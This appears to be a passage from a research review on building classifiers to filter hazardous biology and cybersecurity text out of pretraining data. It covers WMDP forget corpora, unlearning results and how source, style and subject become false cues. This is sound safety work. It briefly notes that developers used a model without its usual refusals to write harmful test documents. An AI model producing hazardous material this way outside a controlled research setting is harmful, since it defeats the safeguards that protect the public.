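A forget corpus should contain the knowledge that its benchmark tests. In *SHRED*, which proposes a new unlearning method, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether the WMDP corpora do. For each question, they took the words of seven or more letters or digits from the correct answer, dropped very common ones, and searched the whole forget corpus for any of the remaining words.

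They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the 1,273 biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When they searched for words from the questions instead of the answers, the figures were 100 and 99.9 percent, so the test is lenient and a match means very little by itself.

Hu and colleagues therefore read the first five cybersecurity matches. Four were coincidences. In one, the answer contained the word "special" and an unrelated document contained "specially". In another, the question was about computer memory addresses and the document was about the addresses that identify network hardware. The other match involved related knowledge, but the document showed a similar command rather than the answer.

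From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus. One fifth of 46.1 percent is about 9 percent, but the larger problem is that they checked only five matches. With one real match in five, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of real matches runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent. Multiplying by 46.1 percent gives a range from almost none of the questions to a third of them. Even this range assumes a random sample, and they took the first five matches. The inspection shows that keyword matches can be spurious, but it provides almost no information about how often they are.

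They did not read any of the biology matches, so nobody knows how many are coincidences. The biology corpus has over 24,000 papers, while Hu and colleagues list the cybersecurity corpus at 1,000 documents. A long word has many more chances to appear by accident in the larger corpus, which could explain part of the gap between the two figures.

The type of question could explain more of it. In the early version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, or 49 percent, were about low-level machine code, program functions or captured network traffic. Many of these require the reader to work something out from the material provided. One of the five questions that Hu and colleagues inspected requires the output of a short program, a number that no collection of documents is likely to contain. For these questions, a missing keyword is not evidence of a poor corpus.

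Hu and colleagues' method, which targets the specific information in a forget corpus, lowered cybersecurity scores by only about 3 to 5 points. Methods that disrupt a model's handling of the whole domain lowered them much further. This difference is further evidence that the corpus covered few of the questions, but a weak method would produce the same result.

Poor coverage probably harms a classifier less than it harms unlearning. A classifier can recognise a new document by its similarity to the positives, even if they don't contain the same facts. It has trouble when the positives lack a whole type of document. The keyword check doesn't measure such gaps, since a corpus could contain every answer but only in journal prose.

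### Textbooks written by a model

Zhu and colleagues tried to replace expert collection with a procedure that needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity". They used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, in three steps:

1. The model divides the domain into 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800.
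3. It expands every bullet point into five textbook-style chapters, which makes 4,000.

The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues compared this textbook set with three others: the WMDP forget corpus, a keyword set of key facts about the domain listed by GPT-4o-mini, and a filtered set of relevant samples that GPT-4o-mini picked from The Pile and TxT360, two large public text collections. They ran three unlearning methods on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with each set, always using Wikitext as the text to retain.

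Their measure, unlearning utility, rewards a model for losing the target knowledge and penalises it for losing anything else:

U = −½S_f + ½S_r

S_f is the percentage change in the WMDP score, and S_r is the average percentage change on three general benchmarks. In one run with the WMDP biology corpus, Mistral's WMDP score fell from 67.5 to 30.9 percent, a relative drop of 54.2 percent, and its general scores fell by an average of 5.2 percent. The utility is half of 54.2 minus half of 5.2, or 24.5.

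The table gives the average utility over the six combinations of model and method.

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP corpus | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Filtered | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |

In biosecurity, the WMDP papers beat the textbook set in five of the six combinations. In cybersecurity, the textbook set has the higher average, but its lead depends on a single run, in which one method applied to Mistral with the WMDP corpus destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics and got a utility of only 2.0. Without that combination, the WMDP corpus averages 17.6 and the textbook set 16.8. The textbook set therefore roughly matched the GitHub scrape, but the scrape is of poor quality.

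The keyword set gave the least predictable results. Its utility of 22.1 in one cybersecurity combination was the best result of all, but in one biosecurity combination, Llama 3 answered as many WMDP questions after unlearning with it as before.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the textbook set's advantage over the keyword set to variety. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the texts in a set repeat one another's wording. When they removed the subdomains, levels and bullet points from the procedure, Self-BLEU for biosecurity rose from 0.76 to 0.93 and utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2. But removing only the bullet points lowered utility more, to 13.5, even though the text was more varied than with all three removed. In cybersecurity, utility stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 whatever they removed. Variety may help, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

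Relevance was also a poor guide to how well a set would work for unlearning. Two large language models compared samples from the sets and picked the one more relevant to the domain. In biosecurity, both picked the textbook set over the WMDP papers, even though the papers had worked better. A textbook sentence defining biosecurity, for example, would be highly relevant but harmless.

The procedure would have produced many such sentences. A quarter of the bullet points were for elementary-school readers, and a chapter at that level is unlikely to be hazardous. Keeping the longest sentences probably removed much of this material, but it selected for length rather than hazard. Commercial models are also trained to withhold dangerous detail. Anthropic used model-written test documents because no labelled data existed, and it had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write the harmful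 ones.

### Why success at unlearning may not carry over

Zhu and colleagues' experiments measure whether a forget set helps to erase knowledge from a trained model. None of them trains a classifier, and a set that helps to erase knowledge can still be a poor source of positives.

Their work on the Harry Potter novels shows the difference. They tried to make models forget the novels, using either excerpts or a model-written textbook about them. Using the textbook gave an average utility of 28.1, compared with 15.9 for the excerpts. But a developer looking for copies of the novels in a pretraining corpus would surely do better with the novels themselves as positives. The textbook has a different style, so a classifier trained on it might find study guides and miss the books.

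The same concern applies to hazardous text. All 20,000 textbook sentences came from one model, so they share its vocabulary and style of explanation. If the negatives are human-written web pages, the classifier can separate the two sets by detecting machine-written prose. The seeds are also single sentences, while the filter has to score whole documents, so length can become a cue, as it did for Nait Saada and colleagues.

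In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) have the target model write its own forget set, arguing that a set from an outside generator may not match what the target model knows. On Harry Potter, they report that this produces more relevant and varied text than Zhu and colleagues' textbook, in half the volume. The method suits unlearning, which aims to find and remove what one model has absorbed, but it takes model-written sets further from what a filter needs. A filter runs before the model exists, and its positives need to resemble the documents in the corpus.

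Xu and colleagues draw one distinction that does apply to filters, between the documents that occur in the training data and an ideal forget set, which would also include every rewording of the same information. A developer's positives need the breadth of the ideal set, because the knowledge will reach the filter in wordings that the developer never collected.

### Reducing the positives to the hazardous fact

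Papers, scraped pages and textbooks surround the hazardous knowledge with harmless text. *RepSelect* (2026), another unlearning paper, tries to leave that harmless text out. It started with a version of the WMDP biology questions that excluded duplicates and questions that test skill. It then kept the 189 questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, because longer answers often consisted mostly of harmless words. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 simple sentences, each paraphrasing the fact that the question tested.

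The final corpus uses only three sentences per question, or 567 in all. Using more made unlearning worse. The researchers think this is probably because the model's first few sentences were its best. They urge others who build such corpora to include only text that is essentially harmful.

Using these sentences as positives would remove some of the false cues in the biology papers. They have no abstracts, reference lists or pages of background, so more of each positive concerns the fact itself. But 567 plain sentences from one model also share a style, and a classifier could learn that style as easily as it could learn journal prose. To prevent this, the developer would need harmless sentences of the same length from the same model as negatives. The set also covers only facts in the benchmark, so a test on WMDP questions could not show whether the classifier recognises any other hazard.

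Hazardous knowledge in a pretraining corpus is mostly surrounded by harmless text, so a developer who wants only harmful text in the positive seeds has to make them less like real documents. A filter trained on isolated facts may miss a hazardous fact in the middle of a long page.

### Changing the positives and nothing else

To find out how positives affect a classifier, a researcher has to change them while keeping the negatives fixed. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a 2024 study, did this for text quality. It trained fastText classifiers on four sets of positives, always with negatives from the same filtered web crawl, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents for each classifier. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged the model's scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

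| Positives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction-and-answer examples, plus popular posts from a forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages, to approximate GPT-3's high-quality sources | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 34.7 |

The choice of positives alone made a difference of 6.3 points. The instruction set performed best, which few people would have predicted by reading samples, since Wikipedia and books look like safer examples of good writing. The experiment does not show why. The instruction documents share a request-and-response format, and the classifier may have picked out that format, the clear explanations that tend to come with it, or both.

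The WMDP work includes no comparable experiment and compares forget sets only by their effect on unlearning. In a simple experiment, a developer could train one classifier on the biology papers, another on textbook sentences and a third on a mixture, all with the same negatives, and compare what they remove from the same corpus.

*Ultra-FineWeb*, a 2025 dataset project, chose its seeds by their effect on a model. Its researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model near the end of its training, added a candidate set of documents to the final stage, and measured whether the model improved. Candidates that helped became positives for a fastText classifier. The test took about 110 hours of GPU time, compared with about 1,200 to train a model of that size from the beginning, which made it practical for the researchers to check their seeds rather than rely on their own sense of quality.

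A similar test for hazard would measure how much a candidate set raises a model's dangerous capabilities, which is closer to the developer's aim than a label is. It would also identify sets with little hazardous content, such as a textbook for schoolchildren or a collection of website menus.

This test faces serious obstacles. The developer would have to train a model on hazardous text, and a model small enough to make the test affordable may not show any dangerous capability. The developer would also need a measure of capability independent of the seeds. If the measure is WMDP and the candidate seeds are papers that supplied its questions, the set will score well because it contains the answers.

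Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. After unlearning cybersecurity knowledge from a Mistral model, they fine-tuned it on one of their own cybersecurity corpora, and its WMDP score recovered. They call this corpus the retain corpus in the text but the forget corpus in the caption of the accompanying graph. If the caption is right, training on the positives can restore the capability they represent. If the text is right, training on general computing documents can restore it too, so a higher score after training would not show that the documents were hazardous.

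## How source, writing style and subject mix become false cues

When the positive and negative examples come from different sources, any trace of a document's source also predicts its label, so a classifier makes fewer training errors by using it. The trace may be leftover page formatting, writing style or an unusual concentration of subjects. Researchers have studied these cues mainly in classifiers of text quality, news reliability and abusive language, and some of their results apply better than others to classifiers of hazardous text.

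### Why the easiest cue comes first

How much a classifier relies on a feature depends on both how reliably the feature indicates the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability. The heading "References" is highly available, since one word is enough to detect it. Whether a passage would help someone do harm is much less available, because that depends on how several sentences fit together.

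To see how the two properties trade off, the researchers built artificial data with two features. A core feature indicated the correct label 90 percent of the time. A shortcut feature was no more reliable, and usually less so, but they amplified it so that it made up more of the input. When the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, neural networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

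A fastText model should be less prone to this bias because it is close to linear. But it mostly ignores word order, so it may be unable to recognise a hazard that depends on how words combine. An encoder can recognise more of these hazards, but it is deep enough to have the bias. The result gives some support for Rathi and Radford's decision to train only a linear layer, although that layer's inputs come from a deep network, which may already represent style more prominently than hazard.

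False cues also tend to come first in time. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove this for a simplified model of a neural network. Let α be the share of training examples in which the false cue agrees with the label, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the false cue and the real one. The network learns the false cue faster at the start of training if

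βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

If the false cue agrees with the label in 95 percent of the seeds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the real cue. At 75 percent agreement, it needs to be twice as strong. At 50 percent, no strength is enough, because the false cue no longer predicts the label.

When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training on every example that lacks the usual cue is higher than log 2, the loss of a classifier that has learned nothing and scores everything 0.5. A hazardous forum post would therefore score below 0.5 at first if most of the other positive examples came from journals. Fazla and Hashemi found, in an experiment on photographs of birds, that a network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

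*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reaches a similar result for a small network, but it concerns how much a cue varies rather than how strong it is. If the false cue varies much less, relative to its size, than the real one, the network's output early in training can depend almost entirely on the false cue, even when the real one is more predictive. A reference list could be such a false cue, because it looks much the same in every paper, while hazardous detail is worded differently each time.

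Once a classifier has learned to recognize posit

ives by their journal style, it learns other cues from them more slowly. With logistic loss, a training document's effect on the classifier's raw output is proportional to the gap between the document's label, 1 or 0, and its score. A positive, labeled 1, that starts with a score of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5. Once journal style alone has raised its score to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the document's effect is fifty times smaller. Positives without journal style would still have a large effect, but a developer who collected positives only from journals has no such documents.

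A classifier may not use every difference between its seed sets. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this kind of reliance in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns in a dataset and kept ten that were associated with a particular label. They then had GPT-4o edit each pattern out of examples without changing the meaning, and checked whether a trained classifier's predictions changed. Predictions from BERT, an older encoder, depended on nine of the ten patterns, while those from RoBERTa, a better-trained relative, depended on six. One pattern that raised the odds of its label tenfold affected neither model's predictions. A list of differences between two seed sets therefore shows a developer only which cues a classifier might use, and the cues it does use may differ from one classifier to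 another.

### Source

A passage of ordinary web text carries more information about its source than most readers would guess. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven public collections of text for training language models, all drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. For each comparison, they fine-tuned a small language model (160 million parameters) on 160 million tokens from each collection, then tested whether it could match unseen passages, 8,192 from each, to the right collection.

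The classifier was right 74.8 percent of the time on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections with very similar cleaning steps, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. With five collections, it was right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Two machine learning researchers tried the easier task of telling C4 from FineWeb. After looking through some examples, they sorted 100 new passages and averaged 63 percent accuracy. The classifier reached 88 percent on this task, and guessing would give 50 percent.

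Two people are a small sample, and more practice might have helped them, since they had seen only a handful of passages and the classifier had seen 320 million tokens. But a developer who reads some seeds and notices nothing odd is in much the same position, and has not ruled out a source cue.

Mansour and Heckel then altered the C4 and FineWeb passages and trained new classifiers on the altered text, to find out which features mattered.

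| Version of the text | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, sentence by sentence, in the same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Original wording, with line breaks, list markers and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten more freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Removing formatting lowered accuracy the most, by 15 points, while rewriting the words lowered it by between 4 and 8. Passages with new wording and little formatting were still distinguishable 66 percent of the time, probably because the two collections differ somewhat in subject. No single feature explained the result, so a developer who removes one trace of the source should expect others to remain.

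Some of these traces come from software rather than from a page's author. The text extractor used for the DCLM collection often inserts blank lines between sentences, which makes DCLM passages easy to recognise. A developer who extracts positives from PDF files of papers and negatives from web pages would create the same sort of difference between the two classes.

This result applies almost directly to hazard classifiers. If all the positives come from one collection and all the negatives from another, the hazard labels are also source labels, and the classifier receives the same training data as in the experiment. Real seed sets would usually be easier to tell apart than those in the experiment. Accuracy was 98.25 percent on six sources that included scientific preprints, GitHub code and Wikipedia. The experiment's collections did not differ in hazard, so it cannot show how much a classifier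 would rely on source if the sets differed in both.

The source of a model-written seed is the model that wrote it. Mansour and Heckel gave GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, prompts from the same collection, and a larger classifier told their answers apart 97.4 percent of the time. If one model writes the positives and another writes the negatives, a hazardous-text classifier can learn to recognise the models.

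A classifier that relies on cues about a document's source does worse on documents from new sources. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, studied classifiers that label news articles reliable or unreliable. Their main dataset gives every article the label of its publisher, much as the WMDP biology corpus gives every paper the label of its collection. For example, an ordinary Daily Mail report about a politician suing a comedian is labelled "unreliable" because a ratings website gives the newspaper a low score for factual reporting.

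A RoBERTa classifier trained on headlines and articles was 96.9 percent accurate when the same publishers appeared in the training and test data. When the test publishers were all new, accuracy averaged 80.4 percent over five random divisions of the publishers, with the best above 90 and the worst below 60. The model did better on new publishers that resembled a training publisher with the same label. Accuracy did not clearly decline on articles from the following year, so the problem was the unfamiliar publishers rather than the age of the training data.

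Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the publishers, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer reflected how reliable a publisher was. A model could then score well only by recognising who published an article. RoBERTa still reached 95.0 percent, compared with 96.9 percent with the true labels. The 96.9 percent is therefore no evidence that the model had learned anything about reliability. Its 80.4 percent on new publishers suggests that it had learned something, though part of that score may come from similarities between publishers.

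Hazard classifiers built on published corpora also learn from documents labeled by source, which caused this drop. But the size of this drop is a poor guide to how large theirs would be. The news dataset had many publishers under each label, so the model had some chance to learn what they had in common. A hazard dataset that takes its positives from one database and its negatives from one crawl offers no such chance, so a classifier trained on it could do worse. On the other hand, some hazardous subjects have a distinctive vocabulary that would still appear in documents from other sources.

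Adding seeds from more sources should help, but it may not remove the false cues from the original seeds. *idSCD* (2026), a method for identifying a text classifier's training datasets, relies on chance associations between keywords and labels that can persist after training on a mixture of datasets.

### Writing style

Style can influence a classifier even when its seeds all come from the same source. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* on three classifiers that score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Developers use such scores to choose training text. The researchers had a large language model restructure each of 100,000 random web pages as a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information, and then scored both versions.

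| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that passed once rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or lower, with a pass mark of 3. In the paper's abstract, the 7 percent figure is for FineWeb-Edu, but in the detailed results it is for NemoCurator Mixtral, and FineWeb-Edu's figure is 6 percent. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average change, yet at a stricter pass mark of 4 it was the least effective of the three and let through about 1 percent of the rewritten pages.

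The effect held across subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 domains and used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 20,000 pages from each. In every domain, the rewritten versions scored higher on average than the originals.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because a well-organised page teaches better than a messy one with the same facts, and the language model may have improved more than the layout. To check the labels, the researchers had master's students score 100 pages by the same criteria that a large language model uses to label seeds for this kind of classifier. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, so the style cue may already have been in the labels that classifiers learn from.

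But 0.77 points is probably too high for ordinary pages. The researchers picked pages whose scores had changed most with rewriting, then sampled evenly across the labelling model's scores. High scores are rare in web text, so even sampling overrepresents them, and a sample with many high scores will also include many overestimates.

This experiment suggests, but does not show, that hazard classifiers also respond to style. Educational value depends partly on presentation, while a dangerous fact is about as dangerous in a forum post as in an encyclopedia, so a labelling model with a good definition of hazard would have less reason to respond to style. But the educational classifiers learned from web pages that a model had scored one by one, so the collection process did not tie style to the label, as it would if the WMDP biology papers were used with web pages as negatives. The educational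 classifiers also resemble the one in EleutherAI's biosecurity filter, since both are fine-tuned encoders.

A classifier's input limit may add to the problem. All three educational classifiers have a limit of 512 tokens, about a page. If a hazard classifier with that limit read only the opening of a scientific paper, it would see the title, author names and abstract, which are full of clues to source and style, but not the methods.

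In a simple classifier, the style cues are visible word by word. The earlier DCLM comparison did not show whether the best quality classifier had learned to recognise clear explanations or just a question-and-answer format. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined that classifier. A fastText classifier turns words into a score in two linear steps, so multiplying the weights from both steps gives each word's influence on the score.

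The words that raised the score most included "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "assistant." Another was "ELI5" ("explain like I'm five"), the name of the forum that supplied some of the positives. Those that lowered it most included "Comment", "Posted", "Re:" and "2012". These words indicate a question-and-answer format, a website or a date, but not whether an explanation is good.

A heavily weighted word has little effect if it rarely occurs, but these cues did change which documents the classifier selected. The three sites that contributed the most text to the selection were a physics forum, a mathematics question-and-answer site and Reddit, none of which was among the top 15 in a random sample of the same corpus. The selected documents averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in the random sample.

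For *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, researchers hid 35 documents of benchmark questions in a large web corpus and had several quality classifiers rank everything. The DCLM classifier stood out for how highly it ranked the benchmark material, although nobody had designed it to detect exam questions. The researchers concluded that the way developers make a classifier's training data can strongly affect how much leaked test material ends up in a corpus.

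The DCLM classifier still worked well for its purpose, because models trained on question-and-answer text do better on tests made of questions. A fastText hazard classifier with textbook chapters or exam questions as its positive examples would learn headings and question words in the same way, but these have no useful connection with danger.

### Subject mix

Hazardous documents are rare, so developers of hazard classifiers look for positive examples where hazard seems likely. Researchers who study abusive language did the same years earlier. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive. A random sample therefore yields very few, so many teams collected posts by searching for words or topics that tend to attract abuse.

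One widely used set of 16,165 tweets, collected by keyword, contained many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and a large share of those were sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. In a set closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were nearly all insults and swear words.

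Wiegand and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the keyword set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 percent of them abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5 percent were abusive, so at most about 7 percent of the tweets the classifier flagged were abusive.

Standard testing did not reveal this. The classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 on held-back tweets from the same dataset, which seemed surprisingly high because most of the abuse in it contained no abusive words. Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered the score to 74.7. On five other abuse datasets, the classifier scored between 53 and 62. By comparison, two classifiers trained on nearly random samples each scored about 85 on the other's data.

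Authorship was also both a source cue and a style cue in the keyword set. Two accounts wrote more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and another wrote 99 percent of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning how three people write.

This finding probably carries over best of those from other fields. Hazardous text is rare for the same practical reason, and developers look for it in the same way. Wiegand and colleagues also found that the problem was worst in datasets where abuse was mostly implicit, in jokes and stereotypes with no abusive vocabulary to learn. Hazardous biology is similar because its words are mostly the ordinary words of biology. The analogy is weaker for topic words, which are slightly more informative to a biosecurity classifier because virology has a real connection with biological hazard, while football has none with abuse.

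When most positives come from one subject, the classifier scores documents on that subject too high and documents on other subjects too low. Suppose a developer's definition of hazard covers virology and toxicology, and hazardous documents are equally common in both. The developer's positives are 98 percent virology and 2 percent toxicology, because a virology collection was easy to get. The negatives are split evenly between the two subjects. As in the earlier example with virology negatives, hazardous detail multiplies a document's density ratio by 12, and its absence multiplies the ratio by 0.42. Subject now also multiplies the ratio, by 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for virology and 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 for toxicology.

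| Document | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous virology | 12 × 1.96 = 23.5 | 0.96 |
| Harmless virology | 0.42 × 1.96 = 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Hazardous toxicology | 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Harmless toxicology | 0.42 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses hazardous toxicology documents. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch them but would also remove every harmless virology document. If the positive examples had been split evenly between virology and toxicology, hazardous documents would have scored 0.92 in both subjects and harmless ones 0.30, and the threshold of 0.5 would have classified all four groups correctly.

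The developer in this example has some toxicology positives. Without any, the ratio for hazardous toxicology would theoretically be zero, but the classifier's actual behavior would be unpredictable. A developer who relies on WMDP for positives has this problem with chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, because it supplies no positives for them.

A better encoder may not solve the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using a dataset where mentions of particular religions, races and sexual orientations correlated with toxicity. They divided the test comments by the group mentioned and by toxicity, then recorded each model's accuracy on the division where it did worst. BERT scored 59.0 percent and RoBERTa 55.7 percent, although RoBERTa had relied on fewer false cues in the sentence task. Better pretraining seems to help a model rely less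 on superficial wording, but the model still learns to associate a subject with a label when the training data links them.

Subject cues can enter even when nobody chooses the seeds by subject. Shum and colleagues built a quality classifier from documents selected by a statistical test. For each document, they ranked a set of language models by how well they predicted the text, then checked whether the order matched the models' ranking on benchmarks. "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" were among the fifteen words that most lowered a document's score in the resulting classifier, so it would mark down a page about the pandemic for its subject, whatever the quality of the writing.

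Little is known about how much these errors harm the language model trained on the filtered text. *DETER* (2026), a study that removed medical text from pretraining, did not vary the quality of its classifier, so it doesn't show how sensitive the results are to false positives or to branches of medicine that the classifier missed. False positives could also do more harm under its method, which trains the model against some of the removed text. If the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless virology paper, the paper would be removed from pretraining, and the model might also be trained to do badly on it.

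### When venue is legitimate evidence

One can reasonably object to calling all of these cues false. If hazardous detail appears mostly in scientific papers, then looking like a scientific paper is evidence of hazard, and a classifier that ignored it would lose useful information. Hermann and colleagues accept that when a shortcut and a core feature are correlated, the statistically best classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, so they measured only reliance beyond that amount. Zhou and colleagues likewise call it simple but useful to block everything from a list of questionable publishers.

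Coarse cues such as topic and format can also account for most of a good filter's benefit. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then drew documents at random in the same mix of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu quality filter selects, without judging the quality of individual pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this random selection averaged 53.8 percent on nine tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for one trained on the filter's own selection and 51.6 percent for one trained on unfiltered text. Matching the filter's mix of topics and formats therefore produced 84 percent of its benefit.

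Style and hazard are also sometimes hard to separate. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their method on film reviews and found many words that correlated with positive or negative labels, but removing a given word while keeping the sentiment hardly changed the predictions. They argue that such words are legitimate evidence because reviewers use them to express opinions. Precise, step-by-step writing may likewise be legitimate evidence of hazard, and the ratings used for the WMDP cybersecurity corpus gave it higher scores. A classifier that responds to procedural detail, unlike one that responds to a reference list, is partly responding to the hazard.

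Venue can be evidence that a document is hazardous, but a filter that relies on it can remove mostly harmless documents and still miss most of the hazardous ones. Suppose that a corpus contains 100,000 virology papers, of which one in 200 is hazardous, and 100 million other documents, of which one in 100,000 is. A virology paper is then 500 times as likely to be hazardous as another document. If the developer removed all the virology papers, 99.5 percent of the documents removed would be harmless. The filter would also miss two thirds of the hazardous documents, because the papers are such a small part of the corpus that they contain only 500 of them, while the rest contains 1,000.

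Venue also doesn't help distinguish papers within a subject, which is where the developer most needs help. All virology papers share the same style, so style cannot rank a hazardous one above a harmless one. Wettig and colleagues found a similar pattern with the DCLM quality classifier. Its mix of topics and formats accounted for only 35 percent of its benefit, so most of the rest presumably came from picking better pages within each kind. It was also the better filter, with an average of 55.1 percent. A quality filter can rely on coarse cues because one decent science page can replace another, but a hazard filter mostly has to pick out documents within a subject.

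When a classifier is trained from seed documents, the weight it gives to venue reflects where the developer looked for seeds, not how hazardous text is distributed across venues. A developer could estimate that distribution by labelling a random sample of the corpus, but hazardous text is so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are almost independent on the open web, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale where 1 means that each determines the other. A collection of virology papers links one topic to one format far more closely than the web does.

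A developer who has measured how hazard is distributed could reasonably use venue to choose which documents to examine more closely, as EleutherAI uses a keyword stage to choose which ones reach its classifier. Removing documents by venue is much harder to justify, because the harmless papers removed would come from the subject in which the developer most needs the classifier to tell hazardous documents from harmless ones.

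## How the choice of negatives places the boundary

The boundary separates documents that score above the threshold from those that score below it. Seed documents fix its position only where positives and negatives resemble each other, because elsewhere many boundaries would separate the seeds equally well. Hazardous documents are scarce compared with harmless ones, so a developer who wants to move the boundary has far more freedom to change the negatives than the positives.

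### Four sources of negatives

The table compares four places to find negatives, assuming that the positives are mostly virology papers.

| Source of negatives | What the classifier has to learn | What it can ignore | Errors that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web text | What a virology paper looks like | Whether the paper is hazardous | Removes harmless virology papers, keeps hazardous text in informal prose |
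| Papers from other fields | The subject and its vocabulary | Journal style and hazard | Removes harmless papers and news stories about viruses |
| Harmless papers from the same field | Whatever distinguishes hazardous papers within virology | Subject and style | Repeats labelling mistakes, gives almost arbitrary scores to unrelated text |
| Hard negatives found by a first-round classifier | Whatever would correct that classifier's false alarms | Cues that caused no false alarms | Keeps hazardous text like any that slipped into the negatives |

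Random web text contains too few harmless virology papers to affect the classifier much. If one document in a thousand is a virology paper, as in the previous section's invented corpus, 25,000 random negatives contain about 25 of them. A set of 25,000 positives that is 95 percent virology contains 23,750 virology papers. Flagging every virology paper would therefore misclassify only about 25 training documents. A developer would need about 5 million random negatives to collect 5,000 harmless virology papers.

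When the negatives are harmless papers from the same field as the positives, neither style nor subject separates the two sets. The classifier must rely on some other difference, which may not be hazard. If the positives were mostly recent papers and the negatives mostly old ones, the names of modern laboratory instruments would separate them just as well.

Finding negatives with a first-round classifier is called hard-negative mining. The developer trains a classifier on easy negatives, runs it on the corpus, has someone check the highest-scoring documents, adds the harmless ones to the negatives and trains again. The developer doesn't have to guess the false cue. In the abusive-language study by Wiegand and colleagues, for example, a first round would have turned up hundreds of harmless tweets about football. Adding them to the negatives would have made the word "football" much weaker evidence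 of abuse.

Mining finds false alarms but not misses, because a hazardous forum post with a low score never reaches the person checking and so is never added to the positives. Mining may still help the classifier catch such posts indirectly. Once harmless journal papers are among the negatives, journal style is weaker evidence of hazard, so lacking that style lowers a document's score less.

### Evidence from text-quality classifiers

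Direct comparisons of negatives come from research on classifiers that select good training text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) compared random web pages with harder negatives. For the harder negatives, they used web-crawl pages that a first classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages tended to be fluent and well formatted but contain little information. The researchers trained a new classifier with these negatives, kept the 10 percent of the crawl it scored highest, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on those pages.

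| Classifier | Random negatives | Harder negatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, trained on French only | 40.89% | 41.67% | 0.78 |
| French, trained on many languages | 40.64% | 41.47% | 0.83 |
| Spanish, trained on many languages | 38.55% | 38.87% | 0.32 |

Models trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.54 percent accuracy on a set of benchmarks in French and 36.35 percent in Spanish.

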